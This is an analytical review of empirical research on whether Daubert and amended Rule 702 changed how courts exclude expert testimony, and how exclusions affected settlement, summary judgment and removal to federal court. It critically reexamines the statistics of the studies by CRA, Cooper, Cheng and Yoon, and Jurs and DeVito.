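CRA's *Patent damages* (2025) analyzes 159 decisions from 2024 on damages experts. Judges excluded at least part of the testimony in about 46% of them, compared with 41% of 165 decisions in 2023. These samples are too small to establish a change of 5 percentage points. If the decisions were independent of each other, the data would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 16. The rate had also moved by more than 5 points under the old wording. CRA reports 48% for 2019, and its *Patent Damages* (2022) gives 40% for 2020 and about 50% for 2021.

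CRA's results show no shift against plaintiffs' experts either. From 2015 to 2024, judges excluded at least part of the testimony of 46% of the defendants' experts who were challenged and 41% of the plaintiffs'. The rate for defendants' experts was about 17 percentage points higher in 2023 and about 8 points higher in 2024.

Three lawyers at the firm Perkins Coie made the other comparison in *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (Ta, Burns and Azih, 2025). They counted 55 written decisions from 2022 and 31 from 2024 on experts of all kinds, in four districts that hear many patent cases.

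| Result | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence admitted | 45% | 42% |
| Some admitted, some excluded | 33% | 56% |
| Evidence excluded outright | 22% | 3% |

Under CRA's definition, which includes partial exclusions, the rate rose only from about 55% to 58%. The drop in outright exclusions, to 3% in 2024, is weak evidence that judges became far more lenient after an amendment meant to make them stricter, because 3% of 31 is one decision. The mix of courts also changed. Delaware accounted for 37 of the 55 decisions in 2022 but 13 of the 31 in 2024, when the Eastern District of Texas, where judges exclude experts less often, accounted for 14. The sample may also be incomplete, since CRA found about 110 decisions from 2023 on damages experts alone in three of the same four districts, although it may have counted experts separately where Ta and colleagues counted whole rulings.

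Ta and colleagues also examined the judges' wording, which changed more than the results did. The share of decisions that cited a presumption in favor of admission fell from 35% to 13%, and the share that appeared to put the burden on the challenger fell from 56% to 31%. In nearly half of the 2024 decisions, judges still referred to the 2000 version of the rule without mentioning the new one. If judges can largely abandon the presumption without admitting noticeably less evidence, the misstatements that Jackson and Trask counted may have had little effect on rulings.

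Neither comparison controls for which experts lawyers chose to challenge, so judges could have become stricter even if the exclusion rate stayed stable. But CRA's data show little sign that the amendment encouraged more challenges, since the number of decisions fell slightly from 2023 to 2024. Many experts in the 2024 rulings had probably written their reports before the new wording took effect, which would have limited the proponents' chance to adapt. CRA quotes three rulings, all from outside patent law, in which the judge wrote that the result would be the same under either version of the rule.

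Defense lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Mickus (2024), who co-chairs the Rule 702 committee of Lawyers for Civil Justice, reviewed more than 100 early rulings in *The First 100 Days of Amended FRE 702* and called the results mixed. The group's notice *The Early Returns Are In*, based on a later article by Mickus and two colleagues, is more confident and claims a "major impact" on admissibility decisions. It cites appeals courts that have told trial judges to follow the rule more closely, but gives no exclusion rates. Such instructions may take years to affect trial rulings, so 2024 may be too early to judge the amendment. By the time of later rulings, judges will have had more time to respond, but lawyers will also have had more time to change which experts they hire and challenge.

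## Court file studies of summary judgment, settlement and trial results

Counts of rulings show how often judges exclude experts, but not what happens to the lawsuits afterwards. Researchers have to trace that through each case's docket, the court clerk's list of motions, rulings and final results. Dockets cover cases that settled and include rulings that judges didn't explain in writing. Few researchers have used them to study experts, because dockets often don't show which cases involved an expert and the older files are on paper in distant archives.

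### Rulings on 2,127 federal motions

The largest of these studies, by Cooper, covers 2,127 motions in 1,017 private civil cases from 2003 to 2014, drawn from a LexisNexis database of Daubert challenges. The cases were before 562 judges in 91 of the 94 federal districts. Cooper left out challenges on technicalities, such as a missed disclosure deadline, and all cases that settled before the judge ruled. An earlier draft, *Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions* (Cooper 2015), shows that 69% of the rulings date from 2006 and 2013, so the study provides little evidence about trends.

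Medical experts faced 31% of the motions, engineers and other technical experts 24%, and accountants 10%. So the sample, unlike the consultancies' counts, includes many of the experts whose exclusion is most likely to end a lawsuit.

Judges limited the testimony in some way in 47% of the motions and struck it entirely in 23%. Defendants filed 71% of the motions and won at least part of what they asked for 50% of the time, compared with 40% for plaintiffs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. About three quarters of the successful motions were therefore against plaintiffs' experts.

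The gap was wider in tort cases, which are mostly claims for injuries. Defendants succeeded at least in part in 52% of their motions and plaintiffs in 37%, and judges struck the whole testimony in 30% of defendants' motions and 16% of plaintiffs'. In intellectual property cases plaintiffs did slightly better than defendants (42% and 39%), close to the equal rates that Sundararaman and Tyler found for damages experts. One would expect this pattern if the gap came from what the experts have to prove, since defendants' experts in injury cases often only rebut the plaintiff's experts.

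Defendants' 50% success rate is well below the nearly two-thirds that Risinger found in district court opinions from the 1990s. Judges may have become more lenient or lawyers may have adapted, but written opinions may also overrepresent exclusions, which would inflate Risinger's figure.

Of the 1,017 cases, about 62% settled, 18% ended in summary judgment and 20% went to trial. Trials are far more common among these cases than in civil litigation generally, because cases that reach a ruling on an expert have already lasted a long time. Plaintiffs won 47% of the trials but only 16% of the summary judgments. The 18% summary judgment rate is far below the 48% that commentators attribute to RAND, but the two figures cover different periods, and the 48% is a share of challenges rather than cases.

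### Whether slow rulings delay settlements

Cooper mainly wanted to test his prediction that slow rulings prolong lawsuits. Courts took a median of 51 days after the last brief to rule, and an average of 84. District averages ranged from about 8 days in eastern Oklahoma to 254 in northern New York.

He used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here a case "survives" until it settles. The hazard is the rate at which cases settle at a given moment, among those that have not settled yet. Cooper used a common version called the Cox model, in which each characteristic of a case multiplies the hazard by a constant factor:

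*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx*)

In this formula, *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard *t* days after the lawsuit began, *x* is the number of days the judge took to rule, and exp(*β*) is the hazard ratio for each additional day. The full model adds similar terms for the type of case, the court, the number of motions and other variables. The estimated ratio was 0.998, so each additional day before the ruling was associated with a 0.2% lower settlement rate.

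This small daily effect compounds. The fastest tenth of rulings took 6 days or less. Compared with a 6-day wait, the median wait of 51 days gives a settlement rate about 9% lower (0.998⁴⁵ ≈ 0.91). Only a tenth of motions waited more than 210 days, and a wait of that length gives a rate about 27% lower than the median wait does. Cooper writes that cases with such long waits are "three times less likely to settle" than those with median ones, but this does not follow from his estimate. A lower rate also means that cases settle later, not necessarily that fewer settle.

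The sample could produce part of this result. Cooper dropped the cases that settled before a ruling, so every case in the sample lasted at least until the judge ruled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the remaining cases settle each month whatever the judge does, and that one judge rules after one month and another after six. The second judge's cases in the sample will last five months longer on average because any that settled before the ruling are missing, and their settlement rate will look lower even though the delay had no effect on settlement.

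This also affects Cooper's advice to judges. Lawyers told him that some judges delay these rulings in the hope that the parties will settle first, and he suggests that the delay may backfire. But his sample leaves out cases that settled before the ruling, which include every case where the delay worked.

Difficult cases might also lead to both slow rulings and late settlements. Cooper tried to remove this distortion with an instrument, a variable that affects how long rulings take but should have no other connection with settlement. He chose the number of felony cases per judge in the district. Felony cases take up judges' time and so delay civil motions, but two companies in a contract dispute have no obvious reason to settle sooner or later because of them. (They might have one if criminal cases also push back civil trial dates.)

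With the instrument, the estimated hazard ratio rose to 1.006, which no longer indicated that delay held up settlements. Cooper kept his original estimate because a statistical test found no significant distortion in it. But the new estimate was so imprecise that the test was unlikely to detect a distortion. Over 45 days, the new estimate is compatible with a settlement rate anywhere from about a quarter lower to more than twice as high.

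How soon cases ended after a ruling is more direct evidence that rulings matter. A quarter of the cases settled or ended in summary judgment within 36 days of a ruling, and more than half did so within 100 days. However, many of these cases were probably close to ending anyway, since lawyers filed the average motion 813 days into the lawsuit and the average lawsuit lasted 1,005 days. Judges also often decided the challenge and the summary judgment motion together. When Cooper left out the cases with simultaneous rulings, the association between delay and settlement remained.

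If rulings lead to settlements by showing the parties who is likely to win, delay should matter most in cases that can't succeed without an expert. Cooper found the expected stronger association for medical malpractice but not for general product liability, where it was equally expected. He tested 20 specific types of lawsuit, so a few could have stood out by chance.

### Why excluding a plaintiff's expert seemed to change so little

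Cooper then compared how cases ended after successful and unsuccessful motions. The last column covers only cases that did not settle.

| Motion and ruling | Settled | Summary judgment | Trial | Plaintiff won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's motion granted at least in part | 61.8% | 18.9% | 19.3% | 25% |
| Defendant's motion denied | 61.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 31% |
| Plaintiff's motion granted at least in part | 60.6% | 7.1% | 32.4% | 42% |
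| Plaintiff's motion denied | 58.8% | 16.0% | 25.1% | 29% |

Plaintiffs won 29% of the time when their own motions failed and 42% when those motions succeeded, a statistically significant difference. The outcome of defendants' motions had no measurable association with later results. Even the share of cases that ended in summary judgment was almost the same whether or not the judge limited the plaintiff's expert.

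This is the opposite of what one would expect from the burden of proof, which makes losing an expert worse for the plaintiff.

Cooper's explanation is that plaintiffs who lost crucial testimony had already settled or lost at summary judgment, leaving only those who could do without it. This is plausible for the trial results. But the 25% and 31% in the table include cases that ended in summary judgment, so losses at that stage should have lowered the first figure. Only settlement could have removed cases weakened by the loss of testimony from the comparison.

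The settlement rates are equal too, but different cases may have settled. After an exclusion, the plaintiff may accept a small sum from a defendant who wants to avoid an appeal, and after a denial the defendant may pay a large one. Because settlement removes cases from both groups at about the same rate, the cases that remain can look alike. Cooper could not observe settlement amounts. He also sorted every case into settlement, summary judgment or trial, so he probably counted a plaintiff who dropped her claim for nothing as having settled.

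Several features of the comparison also make it harder to detect a real effect:

- Half of the defendants' successful motions were only partial. A judge who stops an engineer from giving one of five opinions may leave the claim intact.
- Many of the experts testified about damages, which a plaintiff can often prove in other ways.
- About a third of the rulings came after the judge had already decided a summary judgment motion. Those plaintiffs had passed the stage at which losing an expert does the most harm.
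- The table counts motions, and nearly half of the cases had more than one. If a judge excludes a plaintiff's toxicologist, admits her economist and then grants summary judgment, the case counts once as a summary judgment after a grant and once as a summary judgment after a denial.

The last of these can't be the whole explanation. Among cases with a single motion to exclude an expert, 22% ended in summary judgment when the defendant's motion succeeded and 23% when it failed. A better test would look only at injury cases in which the judge completely barred the plaintiff's only causation expert. Cooper recorded each expert's field and whether the judge granted the motion in full, but did not report that comparison.

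The contrast between the parties is also uncertain. Plaintiffs won 5 percentage points less often after defendants' successful motions, but if each motion is treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from winning about 2 points more often to winning 13 points less often. The equivalent range for plaintiffs' motions is about 1 to 26 points, so the two differences could easily be the same size. The larger difference, for plaintiffs' motions, may not be causal, since plaintiffs with strong cases are probably more likely to win both their motions and their lawsuits.

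Cooper wrote the report for the Searle Civil Justice Institute at George Mason University. The institute calls its board balanced. The 25 members included four judges, several academics and some law firm partners, but 8 were current or retired executives or lawyers of large companies such as Pfizer, General Electric and Wal-Mart. Board members and two anonymous reviewers commented on drafts.

There is no sign that the board influenced the numbers, though companies that defend lawsuits might welcome a finding that exclusions do plaintiffs no measurable harm. The board's interests relate more closely to the recommendations. Cooper suggests that courts hold expert discovery and Daubert motions early in some cases, before the parties exchange most of their other evidence. He models this on "Lone Pine" orders, which require plaintiffs in large injury cases to produce some support for injury and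 causation near the start. Defendants would save discovery costs when claims failed at that stage, but a plaintiff's expert might need the defendant's records to form an opinion. Cooper acknowledges this and would allow limited discovery first.

### South Carolina cases before and after Daubert

Cooper's cases all came after *Daubert*, and each contains a ruling on an expert. Social scientists based mainly at the University of Nevada, Reno, compared cases from before and after the decision and included experts whom nobody challenged. They used files from the federal court in South Carolina, where local rules had required lawyers to file unusually detailed information about their experts. Their sample has 91 civil cases from 1991–92 and 100 from 2005–06.

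| | 1991–92 | 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 100 |
| Experts | 393 | 399 |
| Cases with a challenge to an expert | 8 | 17 |
| Pretrial motions against plaintiffs' experts | 7 | 28 |
| Pretrial motions against defendants' experts | 3 | 4 |

The share of cases with a challenge rose from 9% to 17%, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of motions more than tripled, and nearly all of the growth came from defendants' motions against plaintiffs' experts. In the later period, there was still only about one motion for every 12 experts.

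The grounds for the motions also changed. Only 2 of the 10 early motions challenged the content of the testimony, and the rest raised procedural complaints, such as failure to name the expert in time. In the later period, 25 of 32 motions challenged the content, and 14 of those argued that the expert's claim was untestable or that the method had a similar flaw. Judges in the Federal Judicial Center's 1998 survey almost never gave falsifiability as a reason for excluding testimony, so lawyers may have cited it more often than judges relied on it.

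The average number of experts plaintiffs named per case fell from 3.2 to 2.1, while the average for defendants rose from 0.9 to 1.4, though the defendants' increase was not significant. *Daubert* may have led plaintiffs to drop weak experts before anyone challenged them, which would not show up in counts of rulings. But the number of medical experts fell from 240 to 111, mostly among doctors with no stated specialty, and the researchers had found the early experts in a different kind of court filing from the later ones. Lawyers may once have listed every doctor who had treated the plaintiff and later stopped, in which case the decline has little to do with screening.

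The study shows very little about exclusions, because judges ruled on only 6 of the 42 pretrial motions. The parties settled before a ruling on the other 36. Judges granted all 6 at least in part, but 5 concerned procedure. The only ruling on reliability excluded a plaintiff's fire expert, and the jury then found for the defendant. In another case, the defendant challenged the plaintiff's electrical engineers in a motion for summary judgment, and the parties settled soon afterwards without a ruling.

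Cooper left out these cases. If the pattern in South Carolina is typical, most challenges end in a settlement before the judge rules, and his results describe an unusual minority. A small sample from one district can't show that the pattern is typical, but it suggests that many effects of screening occur between the motion and the ruling, when only the parties know how much the threat of exclusion changed the settlement amount.

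The two periods are also 14 years apart. In interviews, federal judges warned the researchers that *Daubert* was only one of many changes the courts had made to cope with heavy caseloads and more experts.

### Product liability cases in Delaware

The South Carolina study expanded on a pilot project, *The Effects of the Daubert Trilogy in Delaware Superior Court*, in which Waters and Hodge reviewed 126 product liability files and 120 files from murder and rape cases, from 1989–1993 and 1999–2004. They also interviewed 20 lawyers and 13 of the court's 19 judges. Cooper describes the project as a study of 57 cases, which may be the number of civil files with usable information about experts. Both projects received funding from the Project on Scientific Knowledge and Public Policy, based at George Washington University's school of public health.

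Lawyers challenged an expert in 16% of the product liability cases and 8% of the criminal ones, and hearings were even rarer. Judges usually decided from the written arguments and the expert's deposition, and they often granted motions in part. Defendants filed most of the civil motions. Waters and Hodge concluded that *Daubert*'s overall impact had been minimal compared with what people had feared.

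Waters and Hodge did find that cases in the later period more often ended in settlement or summary judgment than in a trial. Their summary gives no percentages, and they thought that better case management and the growing use of mediation and similar methods might explain the change better than *Daubert* does. The "before" period is also an imperfect baseline. According to their full report, Delaware courts had begun to apply similar standards in 1989, and the state formally adopted the three Supreme Court decisions only in 1999.

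The interviews show more clearly how a challenge can affect a settlement. Lawyers used the motions as leverage, because excluding a plaintiff's only expert would probably end the case. Cooper reports that the Delaware study also found that after *Daubert*, a defendant's failed motion tended to lead to a settlement. If grants and denials both lead to settlements, the similar settlement rates after each in his own sample are not surprising.

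Prosecutors, by contrast, continued with several criminal cases after losing a challenge to one of their experts. Waters and Hodge infer that the prosecutors had other evidence against the defendants.

### Summary judgment across all civil cases

If *Daubert* caused many more cases to end before trial, the change might be visible in civil litigation as a whole. The best data come from the Federal Judicial Center's *A Quarter-Century of Summary Judgment Practice in Six Federal District Courts* (Cecil, Eyre and colleagues, 2007), which examined about 15,000 dockets from random samples of cases that ended in 1975, 1986, 1988, 1989, 1995 and 2000.

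The share of cases with at least one summary judgment motion grew from about 12% in 1975 to about 17% in 1986 and 19% in 1988. It then stayed close to that level, with no sign of a jump after 1993.

The share of cases that ended in summary judgment rose from 3.7% in 1975 to 7.8% in 2000. Parties were filing motions in more cases, and civil rights lawsuits, in which summary judgment motions have always been common, made up a growing part of the caseload. After controlling for differences between courts and types of cases, Cecil and colleagues found no statistically significant change over time in how often either side's motions succeeded. Judges therefore don't seem to have become much more willing to grant the typical motion.

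About 29% of the motions had no recorded ruling, often because the parties settled first, and Cecil and colleagues grouped these with the denials. If a plaintiff gave up after the court excluded her expert, while a summary judgment motion was still pending, that motion would therefore count as unsuccessful.

### The 1986 Supreme Court rulings as a rival cause

The researchers collected these data to study a different set of decisions. In 1986, the Supreme Court issued three rulings that made summary judgment easier to obtain:

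- *Celotex v. Catrett*: a party who asks for summary judgment does not have to disprove the other side's claim. If the other side has the burden of proof and no evidence on an essential element, that is enough.
- *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*: the judge has to apply the same standard of proof that would apply at trial, so a slight doubt about the facts no longer saves a claim.
- *Matsushita v. Zenith Radio*: a plaintiff whose theory is implausible needs more persuasive evidence than usual to reach a jury.

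Of the 1986 rulings, *Celotex* matters most for expert testimony. Suppose a man claims that a solvent caused his leukemia. Before 1986, the manufacturer might have had to offer evidence that the solvent was harmless. After *Celotex*, it could ask the judge to exclude the man's only causation expert and then point out that he had no evidence of causation left. The 1986 rulings therefore gave defendants more reason to seek the exclusion of experts several years before *Daubert* made exclusion easier.

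This complicates any comparison that starts in the early 1980s, as RAND's does. If defendants took several years to learn to combine the two motions, summary judgments that followed challenges to experts would have increased in the 1990s even without *Daubert*.

Cecil and colleagues doubt that the 1986 rulings had a dramatic effect, because most of the increase in motions came before them. They think earlier changes in procedural rules and case management may have mattered more. The small rise between 1986 and 1988 may come from an unusual number of asbestos cases that ended in summary judgment. But a small change in the total doesn't rule out a large effect, from either the 1986 rulings or *Daubert*, in lawsuits that depend on experts.

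In a made-up example, 300 of every 10,000 civil cases depend on one disputed expert. Summary judgment ends 20% of them (60 cases) before *Daubert* and 40% (120 cases) after it. Among the other 9,700 cases, 690 end in summary judgment in both periods. The total rises from 750 to 810, or from 7.5% to 8.1% of all cases. The risk doubles for plaintiffs who need an expert, but the overall rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. With samples of about 2,100 cases from 1989 and 3,800 from 2000, chance alone could move the overall rate by about 1.4 points in either direction.

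Later figures have the same limitation. Cecil and colleagues cite data that the law professor Stephen Burbank examined from the federal court in Philadelphia, where 4.1% of cases ended in summary judgment in both 2000 and 2001, 3.4% in 2002 and 4.7% in 2003. These rates are roughly flat, but they cover all kinds of cases in one district and don't separate out the lawsuits that needed an expert.

Looking only at tort cases would help show *Daubert*'s effect, because more of them depend on experts. But asbestos cases probably made summary judgment motions unusually common among torts in 1988 and 1989, the last two years in the series before *Daubert*. A real increase in motions in other injury cases during the 1990s could therefore look like no change or a decline.

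## Comparisons between states and between state and federal courts

The federal courts all switched to *Daubert* in 1993, so researchers who study only federal cases have to compare different years, when much else was changing. State courts allow a better comparison because researchers can compare states that switched with states that did not. *The Daubert Trilogy in the States* (Bernstein and Jackson, 2004) reports that a significant number of states kept their older tests, often the *Frye* test. Others adopted *Daubert* at different times, including Indiana and North Carolina in 1995, Connecticut and Tennessee in 1997, and Alaska in 1999.

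These comparisons are the closest researchers have come to an experiment, but states did not adopt their rules at random. A state's courts might adopt *Daubert* because its judges are already losing patience with weak experts. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, think this is unlikely to distort the comparison much, because judges are largely insulated from short-term politics and few voters care about the test for expert evidence.

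The classification of states as *Daubert* states is also imprecise. Researchers classify North Carolina as one from 1995, but in 2004 its Supreme Court held that the state's test was different from *Daubert*. Indiana's Supreme Court called *Daubert* helpful but not binding. Even judges who knew the decision disagreed about its intended effect. Jurs and DeVito report that in a survey of 400 state judges by Gatowski and colleagues, 32% thought the U.S. Supreme Court had meant to raise the threshold for admitting experts, 23% thought it had meant to lower it, and 36% thought neither. If adopting *Daubert* changed little in practice in some states, a comparison between states will show a small effect even if a real change of standard would have a large one.

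### What a defendant's choice of court reveals

State trial judges rarely publish opinions, so their rulings are hard to count. Cheng and Yoon instead measured how often defendants removed lawsuits from state to federal court. A defendant can generally do this when the parties come from different states and the claim is large enough (over $75,000 at the time of the study). The federal court still applies the state's law on what the plaintiff must prove, but it uses the federal rules of evidence. A defendant in a *Frye* state can therefore get *Daubert* by removing the case. If defendants think *Daubert* is stricter, they should remove fewer cases once a state adopts it, because its courts then already apply the standard.

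Defendants must remove a case to federal court within 30 days of receiving the lawsuit, before most cases settle and before any court rules on an expert. The measure therefore avoids much of the selection effect found in studies of opinions and trials. It also records what lawyers do when their clients' money is at stake, which is better evidence than what they say in surveys.

But a defendant who removes a case gets a different judge, jury pool and procedures as well as a different evidence rule. The rule will change the decision only for defendants who are close to indifferent between the two courts. If nearly all defendants removed every case they could, the removal rate would not respond to the rule at all. Cheng and Yoon answer this concern with a 1981 survey in which 55% of out-of-state defense lawyers preferred federal court and 45% preferred state court. That is reassuring, but the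 survey predates *Daubert* by 12 years, and lawyers' preferences may have shifted since.

Plaintiffs can also distort the measure by blocking removal to federal court. Federal law bars this kind of removal if any defendant is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued, so a plaintiff who wants to stay in state court may sue a local pharmacy along with the drug company.

### Connecticut and New York

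Cheng and Yoon began by comparing two neighboring areas, Connecticut and the five New York counties that make up the federal Eastern District of New York. Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in May 1997, while New York kept the *Frye* test. Both areas border Long Island Sound and have close ties to New York City, so an economic or political change that affected one would probably affect the other.

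They divided the number of tort cases that defendants removed to federal court each year by the number that plaintiffs filed in state court. The totals below add up their yearly figures, leaving out 1997 because Connecticut changed its rule partway through that year.

| | Connecticut | Eastern District of New York |
|---|---|---|
| Removed, 1994–1996 | 168 of 54,754 (0.31%) | 777 of 136,030 (0.57%) |
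| Removed, 1998–2000 | 171 of 57,100 (0.30%) | 960 of 136,610 (0.70%) |
| Change | −0.01 points | +0.13 points |

The rates are low because most state lawsuits are not eligible for removal. The difference-in-differences method estimates the effect of the switch by subtracting New York's change from Connecticut's. This gives a relative fall of about 0.14 percentage points in Connecticut.

Cheng and Yoon report that the difference was not statistically significant and conclude that the switch had no detectable effect. But the estimate is large compared with Connecticut's removal rate, and it is in the direction one would expect if defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter. If Connecticut's rate had risen by as many points as New York's, defendants there would have removed about 250 cases in the later years instead of 171.

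Nearly all of the difference comes from the rise in New York, where the rule didn't change. The method assumes that the two areas would have moved in parallel without the switch, but they were already diverging. Between 1994 and 1996, before Connecticut changed its rule, the rate rose from 0.49% to 0.70% in New York and fell from 0.35% to 0.24% in Connecticut. That divergence is larger than the estimated effect, so the comparison is poor evidence for or against an effect.

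### Sixteen states

Cheng and Yoon then used data from 16 states with usable records and a reasonably clear standard. For the years 1994 to 2000, they estimated

removal rate = constant + state effect + year effect + *δ* × Daubert + error

where "Daubert" is 1 if the state followed *Daubert* that year and 0 if it followed the Frye test. The state effect absorbs lasting differences, such as defendants' distrust of a particular state's juries. The year effect absorbs changes common to all the states, such as a national wave of lawsuits against one industry. What remains, *δ*, is the change in a state's removal rate when it switches, compared with what happened elsewhere.

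The estimate of *δ* was −0.005 percentage points, practically zero, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.17. The effect was also not significant in two versions that gave more weight to states with more lawsuits. Without the state and year effects, removal rates were 0.19 points higher in Daubert states, a significant difference. This is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because the states differed in many other ways. Alaska's removal rate, for example, was high both before and after its switch.

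Cheng and Yoon conclude that the choice between the two tests makes no practical difference in tort cases, but the confidence interval doesn't support quite so firm a conclusion. The average removal rate under the *Frye* test was about 0.78%, and the interval includes a fall of more than a fifth from that rate after a state adopts *Daubert*. The estimate depends on only five of the 16 states, the ones that changed their rule during those seven years.

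Cheng and Yoon suggest that *Daubert* still mattered because it alerted judges everywhere to unreliable science, whichever test their state used. RAND and the Federal Judicial Center had already found that federal judges became stricter. If *Frye* courts did too, a state's formal switch to *Daubert* would add little. This explanation fits the findings, but removal rates can't confirm it, because defendants would have no reason to prefer one court over the other whether *Daubert* had made all judges stricter or changed nothing.

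Cheng and Yoon cite a similar finding from criminal cases. A 2003 study by Pamela Jensen examined 32 state appeals court decisions on three kinds of scientific evidence. Jensen found that states differed widely in how they treated such evidence, but these differences did not correspond to whether they used *Daubert* or the *Frye* test.

If the formal test matters so little, reformers gain nothing from fighting over it. Cheng and Yoon recommend that states adopt *Daubert* for uniformity and do more to teach judges about science. States that want their evidence rules to have more force could also let appeals courts review rulings on expert testimony more strictly. The project that funded the Delaware and South Carolina court file studies also funded Cheng and Yoon's study. The project's main support came from a fund set up by court order in the silicone breast implant litigation.

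### A recount with the opposite conclusion

Jurs and DeVito found this result counterintuitive and went back to the same federal and state databases. They concluded that defendants do treat *Daubert* as the stricter standard. They relied on three comparisons, calculating each with removals as a share of tort cases in federal court and again as a share of tort cases filed in state court.

| Comparison | Share of federal tort cases | Share of state tort filings |
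|---|---|---|
| 13 Frye states, before and after the federal courts adopted *Daubert* (1990–2000) | 25.9% → 32.7% | 0.45% → 0.53% |
| 13 states after 1993, without and with *Daubert* in the state's own courts | 30.3% → 25.1% | No significant difference |
| Arkansas, Oregon and 8 Frye states, before and after the federal courts adopted *Daubert* (1990–1996) | 28.7% → 33.1% | 0.44% → 0.48% |

The percentages in the two columns differ so much because plaintiffs filed about 30 tort cases in state court for every one in federal court.

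In the 13 Frye states, removals to federal court became more common after federal judges switched to Daubert. Jurs and DeVito call this "flight from Frye". But the federal courts in every state switched at the same time, so this is another comparison between earlier and later years. Anything else that encouraged removal in the mid-1990s would produce the same rise.

The comparison with Arkansas and Oregon might have helped to rule out a national trend unrelated to experts, because both states had used a test like *Daubert* since before 1993. Jurs and DeVito reason that defendants there used to stay in state court for its stricter test and lost that reason once the federal courts adopted a similar one. They treat the eight Frye states as controls. By their own reasoning, however, removals should also have risen in the Frye states, because defendants there had a new reason to move to federal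 court. Both their theory and a national trend would produce a rise in all ten states, so the comparison cannot distinguish between them.

The middle comparison is the most useful because it compares states that adopted *Daubert* between 1994 and 2000 with states that did not. Removals made up 30.3% of federal tort cases where the state courts used the Frye test and 25.1% where they used *Daubert*. We would expect this if defendants stopped removing cases once they could get the strict test in state court. But Jurs and DeVito found a significant difference only when they measured removals as a share of federal cases and used logistic regression, the usual method for a yes-or-no outcome. Ordinary linear regression on the same data showed no significant difference.

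Another problem is that the federal denominator includes cases that plaintiffs filed in federal court themselves. Suppose, hypothetically, that a state's federal courts receive 300 removed cases and 700 filed there directly, so that 30% are removals. If plaintiffs file 200 more there, the share of removals falls to 25% (300 of 1,200), although no defendant has behaved differently.

Plaintiffs might file more federal cases for reasons unrelated to experts, or because of the state's switch, since a plaintiff who will face *Daubert* in either court has less reason to avoid the federal one. If the switch is the reason, the fall from 30.3% to 25.1% could be evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers, rather than defendants', think *Daubert* is stricter. Separate counts of removals and of plaintiffs' own federal filings would show which had changed. Jurs and DeVito acknowledge that removal rates capture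 only the defendants' side.

### Where the two teams' counts differ

Jurs and DeVito also tried to reproduce Cheng and Yoon's figures and came close for Connecticut and New York. Over the seven years, they counted 411 removals in Connecticut, compared with Cheng and Yoon's 388, and 2,021 in New York, compared with 2,000. They could match almost every yearly figure by leaving out three categories of lawsuit. One was product liability, and they call its omission a grave concern because such cases often depend on scientific evidence.

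This objection is much weaker than it sounds. The federal database has seven codes for product liability, and Jurs and DeVito's footnote on excluded codes lists only one of them. Their study keeps the other six, including the main code for personal injuries.

Jurs and DeVito's objection to the 16-state data is more serious. They could reproduce only 15 of the 170 removal rates that Cheng and Yoon published, or 66 after leaving out the same three categories. Neither paper explains why the other 104 differ. The largest gaps are in 1994 to 1996, just before two of the five states switched. For Michigan in 1995, for example, Cheng and Yoon give 0.49% and Jurs and DeVito give 1.01%.

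The gaps are large enough to reverse a single state's result. The next table gives the average of each team's yearly rates for the two states that switched in 1997 and for the seven Frye states with complete data.

| | Cheng and Yoon, 1994–96 → 1998–2000 | Jurs and DeVito, 1994–96 → 1998–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1.01% → 1.44% | 1.57% → 1.48% |
| Connecticut | 0.32% → 0.30% | 0.34% → 0.32% |
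| Seven Frye states | 0.56% → 0.79% | 0.81% → 0.82% |

In Cheng and Yoon's figures, Tennessee's removal rate rose by about 0.2 points more than the average Frye state's. In the recount, it fell by about 0.1 points relative to that average. Connecticut's relative fall was about 0.25 points in Cheng and Yoon's figures and almost zero in the recount.

The recount also undermines Cheng and Yoon's tentative explanation for the pattern of removals after 1993. In their figures, removals dropped sharply until 1995 and then recovered. They suggest that defendants at first avoided the untested federal standard and returned to federal court when it proved favorable to them. In the recount, most states have no low point in 1995.

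The corrected counts don't show that adopting *Daubert* had an effect, either. When Jurs and DeVito reran Cheng and Yoon's 16-state analysis with their own counts, the estimated effect was still far from significant (*p* = 0.87, meaning that chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero 87% of the time).

### Which of the statistical objections hold

Jurs and DeVito blame that result partly on Arkansas, Oregon and New Mexico, which had adopted a standard like *Daubert* by 1993. They argue that early adoption affects removals in the opposite direction from late adoption, so the two effects cancel out when a single variable represents both. But Cheng and Yoon's regression begins in 1994, and none of the three states changed its rule after that. The objection would be a good one if the analysis had begun in 1990. As it is, the state effects absorb any constant differences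 between these states and the others, and the three states serve only as a comparison for the five that switched. They could still distort the estimate if their removal rates followed an unusual trend, but they can't cancel it out as Jurs and DeVito describe.

Another complaint is that most state tort cases have nothing to do with *Daubert*. A suit between two neighbors over a car accident can't move to federal court and probably needs no toxicologist. Jurs and DeVito argue that 3 million such filings hide a small effect. The filings make the removal rate tiny, but they don't hide a proportional change in it. If defendants remove 10% fewer cases, the rate falls by 10%, whether there are 1,000 filings or 100,000.

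A related but more serious problem for both teams is that many of the removed cases don't depend on disputed science either, so even a strong reaction among drug and chemical companies might barely change the total. Cheng and Yoon tried to analyze product liability separately, but courts used the category so inconsistently that some removal rates exceeded 100%.

The teams' main statistical disagreement is about what counts as one observation. Cheng and Yoon used one removal rate per state per year, 110 in all. Jurs and DeVito used one row per lawsuit, which gave them 57,640 rows in the federal data. For Connecticut and New York, this choice barely changes the estimate but determines whether it is statistically significant. Jurs and DeVito estimate that removals fell by 0.14 points using yearly rates (*p* = 0.33) and by 0.13 points using one row per lawsuit (*p* = 0.006).

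That certainty is not justified, because the second calculation assumes that each defendant decides independently. A wave of lawsuits against one manufacturer can lead the same few law firms to remove dozens of cases together. In Cheng and Yoon's figures for the New York counties, removals rose from 237 in 1995 to 333 in 1996, while filings hardly grew and the rule stayed the same. If defendants decided independently, a jump that large would happen less than once in a thousand times. If the rate can move that much for reasons unrelated to evidence rules, treating each lawsuit as independent will make ordinary fluctuations look like effects of the rules.

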